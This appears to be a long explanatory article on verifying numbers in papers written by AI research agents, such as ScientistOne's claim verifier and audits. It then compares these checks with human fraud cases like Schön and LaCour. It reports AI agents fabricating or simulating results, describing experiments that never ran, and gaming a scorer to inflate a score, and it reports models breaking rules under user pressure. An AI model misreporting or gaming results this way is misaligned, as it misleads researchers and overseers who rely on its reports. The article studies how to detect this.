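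The eight out of ten tasks in MLR-Bench and the six out of 53 numbers with missing sources in the later study are not directly comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also much older than the models in Into the Unknown, and the studies define a source differently. If a script generates a simulated accuracy of 83.0 and saves it in `metrics.json`, the number has a source run and a matching file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could certify it, but Chen and colleagues would call it fabricated. As with the invented score logged to MLflow, an auditor would need the run's code, duration or file trace to see that the accuracy was simulated.

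*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes simulated experiments less likely but doesn't prevent false descriptions of experiments. The system starts from a published paper and its code, which a coding agent edits but can't run. The surrounding system runs the finished script and treats it as working only if it produces a result file. A failed script goes back for debugging with its error message, so the coding agent doesn't have to decide what to report after a crash.

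A writing agent then receives summaries of the results. For some experiments, the system converts these summaries directly into tables for the paper. Miyai and colleagues say this greatly reduced copying errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend the same approach, and ScientistOne goes further by linking each number to a log line during writing.

Even so, Miyai and colleagues list fabricated descriptions among the risks they found and warn that these are hard to detect. The revision stage seems particularly risky, because the writing agent revises the paper in response to AI reviewers' comments after the experiments are over. If a reviewer asks for another experiment, the agent could describe one that never took place.

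Good reviews are little protection against hallucinated numbers. The system wrote 18 papers, six from each of three published ones, and Miyai and colleagues checked the text of each against its code and results. For one of the published papers, they chose a follow-up that an AI reviewer had scored at 6 over others scored at 6.25 and 6.5, which contained more hallucinated numbers and claims. The AI reviewer had based its scores on the manuscripts alone, without the code and results that Miyai and colleagues used to find the errors.

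## ScientistOne: linking each number to a log line while writing

A finished paper is hard to check because the checker has to work out which of perhaps thousands of recorded values each number came from. An AI research agent can avoid much of this guesswork by noting the source of each number as it writes. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google prototype that works this way. The system, also called ScientistOne, reads the literature on a problem, writes and scores many candidate programs, and then writes a paper about the best one. Every factual claim in its drafts needs a tag identifying the evidence for it.

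### From log line to sentence

Suppose the log for the imaginary learning-rate paper contains these lines:

```
41  old schedule, run 0139: test accuracy 81.2
42  new schedule, run 0147: test accuracy 83.0
43  new schedule, run 0148: test accuracy 81.4
```

ScientistOne starts with a tagged outline. A program checks that every tagged file exists and that the paper's main score matches the best run's. A language model then looks for exaggerated claims, contradictions and unfair comparisons, and the system rewrites the outline to fix them. After at most two rounds of this, it writes the paper section by section. The draft might contain this sentence:

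```
The new schedule reached a test accuracy of 83.0%.
{source: "experimental_log.md:42"}
```

The *claim verifier* extracts the number from the sentence and the number from line 42, and accepts the sentence if they differ by no more than 5%. It allows for tags up to three lines off and for differences in units, so 83.0% matches 0.830. A language model rewrites or removes sentences that fail this check. If the writer had marked the sentence as having no source, the system would have dropped it.

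The system then removes all the tags, so the finished paper doesn't show that the 83.0% came from line 42. Meng and colleagues' project page has 21 generated papers with the code for their solutions, but it doesn't list the logs. Publishing the tags and logs with each paper would let readers repeat the check.

### The 627 passes and 12 failures

The verifier extracted 639 numerical claims from 15 papers, about 43 per paper, and 627 of them passed. Meng and colleagues call this share, 98.1%, the *claim provenance rate*. They inspected the 12 failures by hand and found at most two to four real mismatches. The rest were verifier errors. It treated the "80GB" in a description of a GPU as an experimental result, read the subscript k−1 in a formula as the number −1.0, and compared settings in the methods sections with results in the log.

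The ScientistOne paper reports no similar inspection of the 627 passes, so we don't know how many have the wrong source. The rate is high partly because the system uses the same verifier to find and repair bad sentences before it finishes a paper.

### An audit of the submitted files

The provenance rate can't be used to compare ScientistOne with systems that don't produce tags. Meng and colleagues therefore also ran an audit that used only the paper, solution code and references each system submitted. Five systems, all using the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote three papers on each of five computer-systems problems. The audit reran the code to check each paper's main score, looked for code that broke the task's rules, searched for each reference in academic databases, and compared the described method with the code.

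| System | Main score reproduced | Code broke the rules | References not found | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | Not comparable | 0 of 159 | Not comparable |

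The first column covers 12 papers per system because the score for one problem depends on hardware speed. Two entries are "not comparable" because The AI Scientist v2 submits its whole experimental script and its design is poorly suited to these tasks.

The first column provides little evidence that tags help, since DeepScientist reproduced 11 of its 12 scores without them. A score that couldn't be reproduced wasn't necessarily false. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed in the audit because the submission lacked helper files they needed.

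Papers that pass can also be misleading. One ScientistOne program, for a problem about arranging tables of data, inflated its score by moving values between columns in a way the scoring program didn't detect. Only one of the five AI judgements flagged it, so it counts as one of the 15 that followed the rules. The log, the paper and a rerun could all show the same inflated score. The one ScientistOne paper whose method didn't match its code described a search guided by a language model, but the program never called one.

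The last column may depend heavily on the version of the system or the audit. The abstract of another version, *Scientist One*, reports a match in only 7 of 15 papers. Google's researchers built ScientistOne and the audit, and they also adapted the competing systems to the tasks. People reviewed every failure reported in the first three columns, but nobody searched systematically for failures that the audit had missed.

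### A matching number from another condition

For numerical claims, the verifier compares only the numbers, not the words that describe them. Suppose the agent also tried the new schedule without warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training), and line 58 of the log records an accuracy of 84.1 for that run. If the writer drafts "With warm-up, the new schedule reached 84.1%" and tags line 58, the sentence passes because the numbers match, even though that run had no warm-up.

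The audit found an error of this kind in a paper by The AI Scientist v2. The program the system had selected scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, a score from an ablation of one component. The paper had no tags, but a tag linking that number to the ablation's log line would have passed the verifier. ScientistOne's separate rule for the main score would have caught this error, but that rule doesn't cover the dozens of other numbers in a paper.

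Comparing the words as well as the numbers would help, as it did in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker, but that comparison also rejected 40% of the traceable numbers. Tags might reduce these rejections, because the program would have to compare the sentence with only one log line.

### A tolerance wider than the improvement

Rounding requires some tolerance, but much less than 5%. Suppose the draft gives the old schedule's accuracy as 79.2% and tags line 41, where the log has 81.2. The two numbers differ by 2.5%, so the sentence passes, even though the error increases the new schedule's reported improvement from 1.8 points to 3.8.

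Differences this small matter in ScientistOne's own results. On a problem about the cost of sending data across cloud networks, its best solution cost 618.08, which is 1.3% less than the best human solution at 626.24. That difference is about a quarter of the tolerance. A stricter rule would accept a number only if the logged value rounds to it, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker does. The audit's tolerance for main scores is also narrower, at 1% or three standard deviations of the score over repeated evaluations, whichever is larger.

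### Who writes the log, and which runs are in it

Meng and colleagues explain that the agent developing the solution also maintains the experimental log. The log is therefore a declared record, and a pass shows only that the paper agrees with the agent's own account.

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's announcement of the system under a new name, suggests a stronger record. It says the raw outputs of the evaluator, the program that scores each solution, go into a "strict, read-only record". The two descriptions of the system don't settle whether this record is the same file as the agent's log. If the tags point to the evaluator's outputs, the log is at least partly an observed record. If they point to the agent's log instead, a log written by the surrounding application, like K-Dense BYOK's, would be better evidence.

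Most of ScientistOne's attempts don't appear in the paper. In its standard configuration, the system explores 25 candidates and evaluates up to four versions of each, then selects the highest-scoring solution that doesn't appear to break the rules. A log of all the evaluator's outputs would include the rejected attempts, but the verifier would not check them, because it starts from the sentences in the paper.

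On the computer-systems problems, rerunning the selected programs reproduced their scores, so luck probably contributed little. The risk is greater on MLE-Bench, a benchmark based on past data-science competitions. Its official rules allow one submission for a test score, but Meng and colleagues disclose that they let the agent request up to 16 scores and use them to select its best models. If a paper omitted this change, all its numbers could still match the log, even though luck had partly determined the final score.

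### Recalculating a result and judging what it supports

Some numbers don't appear on any log line because the writer has to calculate them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, report that a new memory system for AI agents reduced the average text per question by 64.2%. The records give 2,844.1 tokens for the old system and 1,017.2 for the new one, so the calculation is:

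```
1 − 1017.2 / 2844.1 = 0.642
```

The audit recalculates quantities like this from the values it retrieves. Under its rules, a matching number isn't enough to establish where a claim came from or which component caused an improvement. The new memory system also answered questions better, but tests with some of its components removed were missing, so the records support a claim only about the whole system. The rules also don't allow a report to be the only evidence for its own claims.

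Wang and colleagues have built and tested this design. Their AI research agent, XCIENTIST, retains the records that the audit needs, and they audited its claims alongside those of three other systems on three research problems. A language model judged whether the evidence supported each claim, contradicted it or was insufficient. Adding up the counts for claims about experimental results gives:

| Claims by | Supported | Contradicted | Insufficient evidence | Total |
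|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 129 | 1 | 7 | 137 |
| The three other systems | 113 | 6 | 52 | 171 |

XCIENTIST's main advantage was that its records more often contained enough evidence to judge a claim. Across all types of claim, 198 judgements had ended in "insufficient evidence". When GPT-6 Astra searched more widely, it found support for 135 of these and contradictions for 35, and left 28 undecided. Most of the unresolved claims were therefore probably true, though these labels are uncertain. People who reviewed 20 selected judgements, sometimes with additional evidence, changed six of them.

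### Keeping the claim, its evidence and the check

ScientistOne's tags disappear from the finished paper. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin and colleagues propose storing each claim, its evidence and the result of the check as separate, permanent records. One of their examples, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
claim      claim_23        reported value 87.4
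evidence   run7_metrics    recorded value 84.7
check      metric_checker_v2    fail
```

The reported value is 3.2% too high, so it would pass ScientistOne's 5% check. In Yin and colleagues' design, the evidence record can also identify the field that the writer used. For the 84.1 in the earlier example, the record could include "without warm-up", which a checker could compare with the sentence. A later checker can disagree with an earlier one without erasing the earlier result, and a reader can search for every claim whose check failed or is missing.

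The design also covers rejected candidates, which would make unreported runs easier to find. Like a `.science` package, it lists private files even when a laboratory withholds them.

This is an untested specification. Yin and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims in AI-written papers with and without the records. They acknowledge that the records are useful only if they reduce the reviewers' work. Deciding how much to record is difficult in practice, since an agent may create thousands of temporary files that have no bearing on any claim.

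### Requiring a person's approval

A person can judge what can't be settled by comparing numbers. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes eight approval gates for papers written with a language model. At the evidence gate, the paper's owner must reject numbers that can't be traced. At the claim gate, each claim needs an identifier for its evidence (such as a run identifier or file hash), a label such as "fact" or "inference", and the owner's approval.

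Paper Pilot is a set of instructions for ordinary chatbots, with a worked example. No software checks the evidence records or enforces the gates. Jha and colleagues tested a shortened version of the instructions on two older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. Their main test used real papers and checked for fabricated citations. For GPT-5.2, 34 of 135 citations were fabricated without the instructions, compared with none of 60 when it was given them.

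In a preliminary test on numbers, models were given invented datasets and asked for results that the data didn't contain, such as a p-value or the time needed to process an image. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 made up a number in 22 of 30 cases. With them, it marked the number as missing in all 30. GPT-4o mini still made up a number in 16 of 60 cases with the rules.

Models can also break instructions when a user pressures them. In another citation test, a user told the models that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders for missing references. GPT-4o mini then broke the rule in 26 of 36 cases and GPT-5.2 in 2 of 24. It would be easier to persuade a model to break a rule than to get past software that blocked unsupported claims. None of these tests measured how well a person makes decisions at a gate, so we don't know how often an owner would notice that the 84.1 came from the version without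 warm-up.

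## Fraud cases in which the raw data could not be produced

Research by people already has gates like Paper Pilot's, because coauthors, advisers, referees and editors can all refuse to approve a claim. In the four cases below, all involving human researchers, prominent results passed these gates, and nobody later produced raw data that outsiders could confirm. Honest researchers lose files too, so it matters in each case how much of the evidence of fraud was missing records and how much was something investigators found.

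### Jan Hendrik Schön: deleted files and repeated curves

Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported that organic materials could work as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other groups could not reproduce the results. According to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct*, some of Schön's colleagues then noticed that a paper in Nature strongly resembled one in Science, though the two were about slightly different materials. They told a physicist at Princeton, and outside scientists alerted Bell Labs management.

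In May 2002, Bell Labs appointed a committee of five to investigate possible scientific misconduct in Schön's work. When the committee asked for the raw data behind some of the papers, it found that Schön had deleted virtually all of it, reportedly because an old computer lacked enough memory (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). He had not kept systematic laboratory records. No working devices remained, because some had broken during measurement or transport and Schön had thrown others away. With minor exceptions, he had made and measured the devices alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results.

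Beasley and colleagues concluded from these gaps only that they could neither confirm nor refute the results directly. Poor records can also result from sloppiness rather than fraud. Bell Labs managers at first accepted that explanation when they heard of problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

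The positive evidence came from electronic drafts of many papers, which happened to still contain the numbers behind their figures. One figure showed the electrical resistance of a plastic, polythiophene, at four densities of electric charge. The committee found that one of the curves, divided by 3.96, matched another at every point but one. Two real measurements would each have their own random noise, so their ratio would vary from point to point. Schön agreed that these data were invalid but could not explain how they had arisen. Beasley and colleagues called this a clear case of misconduct.

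In a paper on carbon-60, Schön replaced part of a measured curve with a mathematical function, and told the committee that "a smoother curve would look much better". The results in an unpublished paper about coating devices with thin films were so regular that they would have required about 5,000 measurements.

The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. Of the other eight, two had no clear relationship to a publication, and six were troubling but lacked compelling evidence. Virtually all the raw files were gone, so the committee could also have upheld those six if it had treated missing data as proof.

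A run record with an output file for each curve would have made the polythiophene figure harder to produce, because Schön would have needed a separate measurement file for each charge density, with a plausible time and device. Hashes alone would not have exposed the copying, because multiplying a curve by 3.96 changes its hash. A program that calculated the ratio between curves could have found it. A simpler safeguard would have been measuring equipment that sent each file directly to a server Schön couldn't edit. The equivalent for an AI research agent is a results file that the surrounding system copies as soon as a run ends.

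A colleague watching the work could also have helped. Schön coated the devices at his former laboratory in Konstanz, Germany, and some physicists found it hard to understand why the senior coauthor, Bertram Batlogg, had never gone there to watch. Batlogg did ask for additional data and experimental details, but later acknowledged that these requests had not been enough. The committee cleared all the coauthors of misconduct, though it questioned whether Batlogg should have insisted on extra checks because the results were so exceptional.

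The journals' referees were unlikely to catch the problem. Donald Levy, who edited a chemical physics journal, told Physics Today that referees have to assume good faith and that screening every paper for fraud would damage science. His view is reasonable for referees, who have only the manuscript, but it leaves the checking to coauthors and employers, who have access to the equipment.

Bell Labs responded with a new policy requiring researchers to strike out old text in their computer files instead of erasing it, and to archive the files. Like K-Dense BYOK's notebook, the policy preserves old entries whether or not they were true.

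### Michael LaCour: a public dataset with no survey behind it

In 2014, LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the political scientist Donald Green reported in Science that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters feel much warmer towards gay people. They also reported that the change lasted over a year. LaCour posted a dataset with repeated answers from 11,948 voters. In each wave of the survey, voters rated their feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 and answered a question about same-sex marriage.

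David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and planned to extend it. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) gives a timeline of what followed. Early in 2015, the pair noticed that the voters' answers were unusually stable and that unusually many people had agreed to take part, but they set their doubts aside. On 6 May they started a pilot, and the response rate was far below the 12% LaCour had reported.

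On 15 May they contacted the survey firm they believed had done the original work, hoping to use the same methods, and asked for the employee they thought had helped. The firm replied that it didn't know of the project, had never employed anybody by that name and could not have carried out many of the recruitment procedures in the paper.

This reply alone did not rule out a mistake, since Broockman and Kalla might have contacted the wrong firm. But it was stronger evidence than a lost file, because a firm that had recruited thousands of voters should have had contracts, invoices and staff who remembered the work, and LaCour could not have erased all of that.

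Broockman and Kalla returned to the dataset that day, and Peter Aronow joined them the next. LaCour might have innocently posted the wrong file, perhaps one simulated for a course. To check, they used the file to recalculate one of the paper's main results and got exactly the published effect of 6.8 points. The published result therefore did come from a data file, and the problem was in the connection between that file and the voters it was supposed to describe.

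They then compared the first wave of answers with the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP), a national survey to which LaCour had access. For every score on the thermometer, the share of people at or below it differed by at most 0.9 percentage points between the two datasets. With other surveys, the largest gap was between 17 and 28 points. Even the Californians in CCAP differed from LaCour's voters by 6 points, although LaCour's voters supposedly all lived in Los Angeles County.

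The later waves were odd in another way. People tend to choose round numbers on a thermometer, especially 50. In one of LaCour's two studies, the voters whom no canvasser had visited did this only once:

| Share of answers | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 19.2% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Exactly 0 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

Broockman and colleagues could reproduce this pattern with a simple calculation:

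```
later answer = round(CCAP answer + random noise)
               noise: normal, mean 0, standard deviation 8.4
               below 0 becomes 0; above 100 becomes 100
```

The noise moves almost everyone off 50. It also pushes some people who started near the bottom below 0, and the last line sets all of those scores to exactly 0. A statistical test could not distinguish the simulated answers from LaCour's third wave.

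In LaCour's data, people who answered 50 in the first wave gave later answers that were unrelated from wave to wave, as they would be if somebody had added fresh noise to the first wave each time. A change in the survey's layout might explain why people stopped choosing 50, but those who really felt slightly warmer than 50 should then have tended to score above it in every later wave.

Broockman and colleagues didn't regard any single irregularity as definitive. Their case depended on eight irregularities together and on one simple procedure that could explain them all. CCAP was not generally available, and they found a copy only by luck, because a researcher who had written an unrelated paper had posted it.

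They sent Green their report on 17 May, and Green agreed to retract the paper unless LaCour could answer it. Green then told them that LaCour had confessed to falsely describing at least some details of the data collection, and sent Science a retraction letter on 19 May, four days after the call to the firm. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) adds that LaCour admitted that $793,000 in research grants had never existed, and that he appears to have forged an email and invented a representative of a research firm. These admissions concern the funding and the data collection, while the evidence for where the numbers probably came from is the CCAP comparison.

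The most useful record would have come from the firm, such as an invoice or a signed message with the hash of the file it had delivered. A hash computed by LaCour would only have confirmed that the posted file hadn't changed since he computed the hash. Green helped the critics once they raised concerns, and one of his suggestions led them to another irregularity. Their timeline starts after the paper's publication, so it doesn't show whether Green had earlier asked for the firm's original files. Anyone who had called the firm then could have learned what Broockman and Kalla learned in May 2015.

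### Surgisphere: a database that no auditor could examine

Surgisphere, a company in Chicago, said it had a registry of patient records from hospitals around the world. Its founder, Sapan Desai, was a coauthor of two influential papers about COVID-19. One, *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020), covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Of the patients given hydroxychloroquine alone, 18.0% died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of those given none of the drugs studied. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, the death rate was still about a third higher. The other paper, in the New England Journal of Medicine, covered heart drugs in 8,910 patients at 169 centres, according to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*.

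The Lancet paper described the data's provenance at length. Supposedly, software copied all the data from each hospital at regular intervals and staff checked them against financial records. The paper also mentioned two ISO certificates, but these concern how an organisation manages quality and information security, and are not evidence that a particular hospital sent particular records. In the terms of a run record, the whole description was declared, and it covered how the registry was supposed to work, not what had arrived from which hospital on which day.

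Readers raised concerns soon after the Lancet paper appeared on 22 May 2020, and Desai's three coauthors arranged an independent review with Desai's consent. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, explain that the reviewers were to trace the records to their source, check that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. For this they needed the full dataset, Surgisphere's client contracts and the full ISO audit report. Surgisphere refused to transfer any of these to the reviewers' servers, saying this would break client agreements and confidentiality rules. The reviewers withdrew, and the three coauthors retracted the paper two weeks after publication.

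The New England Journal had retracted its paper a day earlier. In *Retraction* (2020), Mehra, Desai and colleagues wrote that "all the authors were not granted access to the raw data" and that the data could not be given to a third-party auditor either. This could mean that only some of the authors had access or that none did. MyJoyOnline took it to mean that none did and found this perplexing, because Desai was one of the authors and ran the company that supposedly owned the data.

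Neither retraction established that Surgisphere had invented patients. The authors cited their lack of access to the data and did not present a copied curve or a matching dataset like those in the first two cases. Hospitals restrict the sharing of patient records, so an honest company might also have to refuse access. The lack of access still justified a retraction, because a paper's authors need grounds for believing their data, and the coauthors no longer had any. *Open science saves lives* lists the two papers among four peer-reviewed articles about COVID-19 that journals retracted soon after publication over potential fabrication or falsification.

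A third paper, never published in a journal, reported death rates of 0.7% with the drug ivermectin and 18.6% without it. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that a new version, posted soon afterwards, gave the rate with ivermectin as 1.4%. The change may be innocent, because the new version compared matched patients instead of overall averages, which could by itself produce a different rate. Nobody could check either figure without the records.

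Some checks would have been possible despite confidentiality. Each hospital could have signed a statement giving the date, the number of patients and the hash of the file it had sent. The statement would contain no patient data, and an auditor could have promised not to publish the hospitals' names. The auditor could then have called a random sample of the 671 hospitals to confirm that they had sent data. If half of the hospitals had never sent any, the chance that ten picked at random would all truthfully confirm is about 0.1%. If only a tenth had never sent any, ten calls would miss all of them about 35% of the time, and thirty calls about 4% of the time.

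This check would have been possible before publication, when it would have mattered most. Neither retraction states whether anyone, including the journals' referees, had asked for the data by then. Doctors given a database by one company are in a similar position to a researcher given results by an AI research agent. The doctors can repeat the statistics on the table, but that doesn't tell them whether the rows describe real patients.

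### Aidan Toner-Rodgers: an unnamed company and a false agreement

In November 2024, Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an experiment in which an unnamed American company had supposedly given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more prototypes, and the best scientists gained most. The paper was widely discussed, and witnesses cited it to Congress within weeks.

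The first important question came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that he wrote to two of Toner-Rodgers's professors, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, on 5 January 2025. Elkan knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a successful tool secret. The professors looked into it and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

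In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT had told the author to withdraw the paper from the public server where it was posted, and when the author didn't, MIT asked the server to mark it as withdrawn. Autor and Acemoglu told readers not to rely on the findings.

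MIT cited student privacy laws and did not disclose the outcome of its review. Readers therefore can't tell from its statement which records the committee requested, whether Toner-Rodgers produced any, or whether the committee found false data as well as missing data. "No confidence in the provenance" is consistent with all of these possibilities. It is a strong judgement by people who had access to more evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

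Toner-Rodgers told other students in a WhatsApp message that the data were real, but that the company had wanted to pull out, so Toner-Rodgers faked an agreement to use them. If this is true, the experiment might still have taken place, even though the document meant to prove permission was false.

Other evidence makes that account hard to believe. Corning and 3M both told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. The paper never named the company, though, and *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector by somebody trained in materials science, lists DuPont and Dow as further candidates. Corning also complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization in January 2025 about the web address corningresearch.com. The organisation found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controls such an address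 can send emails that seem to come from the company. It isn't publicly known whether Toner-Rodgers sent any such emails.

Figures also changed between two early drafts. The number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft, and the share of ideas that came from the AI tool fell from over three-quarters to 57%. A researcher might have redefined a team or corrected an error, so these changes don't prove fabrication. If each draft had come with the hash of its data snapshot and the code that counted the teams, an adviser could have asked for both snapshots and seen whether the data or the definition had changed.

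The BS Detector argues that the data were probably invented from the start, partly because every result was so clear. It also points out that a chart of how new the materials were closely resembles one in a drug-development paper that Toner-Rodgers had cited, though the pattern makes little sense for materials. This resemblance is weaker evidence than Schön's two curves, because the committee had the numbers behind the curves and could calculate their ratio. But the post shows what a specialist could have noticed by reading Toner-Rodgers's paper without access to the data.

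Toner-Rodgers was the only author, so there were no coauthors to ask for the files. Dugan and Lahart could not establish what the professors had seen, because Autor, Acemoglu and MIT declined to discuss the investigation. The paper had been submitted to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, and according to The BS Detector, Toner-Rodgers's website said the journal had invited a revision. If that is true, its referees had probably read the paper without raising a fatal objection. MIT's economists have since discussed whether to examine the raw data behind graduate students' papers, which suggests that such checks were not routine.

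Examining the data might not have been enough, because LaCour's data were public for months before anyone matched them to CCAP. An adviser would also have needed to confirm the experiment with the company, using contact details found independently. A message to an address that Toner-Rodgers supplied could have gone to corningresearch.com. Broockman and Kalla avoided this problem by asking the survey firm directly about its supposed employee. Similarly, a signature on a record is useful only if the reader knows that someone other than the author controls the key, which K-Veritas tries to ensure.

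## How missing and disputed records are weighed as evidence

The committee that investigated Schön did not treat the deleted files as proof of fraud. For much American biomedical research, a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, governs how investigators may use missing records. It covers work supported by the Public Health Service, including the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Health and Human Services revised it in 2024.

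### Destroyed, withheld and absent records

Under the current federal regulations in the eCFR, the institution or HHS must prove misconduct by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. It must show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The accused researcher must prove any separate defence to the same standard, but whoever decides the case must also give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error.

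The rule lists two situations in which missing records count against the researcher:

| Records | When they are evidence of misconduct |
|---|---|
| Destroyed | The institution proves that the researcher destroyed them intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations |
| Withheld | The researcher claims to have them but refuses to provide them on request |
| Absent for another reason | The rule doesn't list this situation |

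Even in the first two situations, the missing records are only "evidence of research misconduct", which the institution has to weigh with the rest of the evidence. Surgisphere's refusal to hand over its database resembles the second situation, though the rule applies only to PHS-supported research. Neither situation covers a researcher who deleted files years before anyone complained.

The 2005 version, which FindLaw reproduces, also listed the "absence" of adequate records, subject to conditions that the institution had to prove. HHS explains in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) that the listed situations are not exhaustive, and that an institution may draw an adverse inference (a conclusion against the researcher) from other facts if appropriate. This limits the effect of removing "absence" from the list. The new text applies to allegations an institution receives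 from 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 text unless the researcher and the institution both choose the new one in writing.

### An editor's 41 requests for raw data

Journal editors can ask for records without accusing anybody. Miyakawa (2020), in *No raw data, no science*, describes doing this as editor-in-chief of the journal Molecular Brain. Of the 180 manuscripts that Miyakawa handled from 2017 to 2019, 41 had results that seemed "too beautiful to be true", for example because the error bars were very short for so few samples. Miyakawa asked for the raw data before sending these papers to reviewers:

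| Outcome | Manuscripts |
|---|---|
| The authors withdrew the paper without sending data | 21 |
| Miyakawa rejected the paper because the data were insufficient | 19 |
| Reviewers received the paper, and the journal accepted it | 1 |

Of the 19 rejected papers, nine came with partial data or none, and in seven the data didn't match the reported results. Fourteen of the 40 unsuccessful papers later appeared in other journals, 12 of them in journals whose policies require or recommend sharing data with readers who ask. For each of those 12, Miyakawa asked the authors for the data behind one figure. Ten groups didn't reply, one refused, and one sent a single sample per condition when there should have been six.

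Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed, but says nobody knows how many of the papers were fabricated. Some authors may not have wanted to do the work of collecting and uploading their files, or may have preferred a journal that didn't ask for them. Others may have wanted to keep the data for later papers, though Miyakawa doubts this because most of the requests were for simple images. In the same letters, Miyakawa also asked for exact p-values and corrections for multiple tests, so some authors may have withdrawn to avoid those requests.

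There is also no comparison group. Miyakawa didn't request data for the other 139 manuscripts, so we don't know how often researchers with unsuspicious papers would have failed to provide it. If half of them had also withdrawn, the 21 withdrawals would be weak evidence of anything. In Miyakawa's Twitter poll, 53% of 227 life scientists guessed that more than two-thirds of such papers were fabricated, but they hadn't seen the manuscripts, so the poll only measures how suspicious they were.

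The seven mismatches are more informative than the withdrawals because someone can compare the data with the paper. The mismatches could still be honest mix-ups, as many of the numbers taken from the wrong source in agent-written papers probably were.

### Thereza Imanishi-Kari: real notebooks with disputed dates

Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at MIT, had records for her work, and the dispute was about when she had made them. In 1986 she, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others reported in the journal Cell that inserting a gene into mice changed the range of antibodies the animals produced. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, then found 17 pages in a colleague's notebook that seemed inconsistent with the paper. Scientists at Tufts University, MIT and NIH investigated and found errors but no misconduct.

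In 1988 a congressional subcommittee subpoenaed the data. Imanishi-Kari had kept much of it as loose pages and paper tapes from gamma counters, machines that measure the radioactivity of samples. On a lawyer's advice, she arranged these in a binder, now known as the I-1 notebook. The subcommittee then had the US Secret Service examine it. The examiners compared the ink and colour of the tapes with those in other researchers' notebooks, and studied the pens, the paper and the impressions that writing leaves on the page below. The government later argued from such tests that she had written five pages in 1986, although they were dated 1984.

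According to MIT News, NIH's fraud unit accused her in 1991, largely because of the Secret Service's findings, and recommended barring her from research grants for ten years. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which replaced that unit, reached the same conclusion in 1994. According to the Public Health Service's *ORI Finds Researcher Guilty of Misconduct* (1994), ORI found against her on 19 charges, based on statistical analysis, the Secret Service's work and scientific evidence.

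Imanishi-Kari appealed to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board, where a panel of two board members and an independent scientist held a six-week hearing. In its decision, *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582 (1996)*, the panel rejected all the charges as unproven.

The main problem was that the examiners had treated the I-1 notebook as a chronological record she had written during the experiments. Witnesses on both sides had seen her keep data in loose piles and folders. She organised them later, when she was preparing a paper or could no longer stand the mess, and many of her dates were estimates. As the HHS Departmental Appeals Board pointed out, even if she wrote a page in 1986, the data on it could be from 1984.

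The examiners also had no reliable idea of what a normal notebook looked like. They compared hers with those of other MIT researchers, which ranged from bound volumes with numbered pages to folders of loose paper. They avoided learning about the science to stay objective, so they found it suspicious that she had cut tapes into strips. She often did this to line up results from different experiments.

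The statistical evidence depended on assumptions about how the counts should vary, and ORI had not shown that those assumptions were valid for these experiments. One of ORI's two statisticians testified that he would not conclude from the statistics alone that she had fabricated the data. The alleged fabrications also made little sense, because most of the questioned data weren't in the paper and many of the disputed pages had poor or bizarre results that did nothing to support it.

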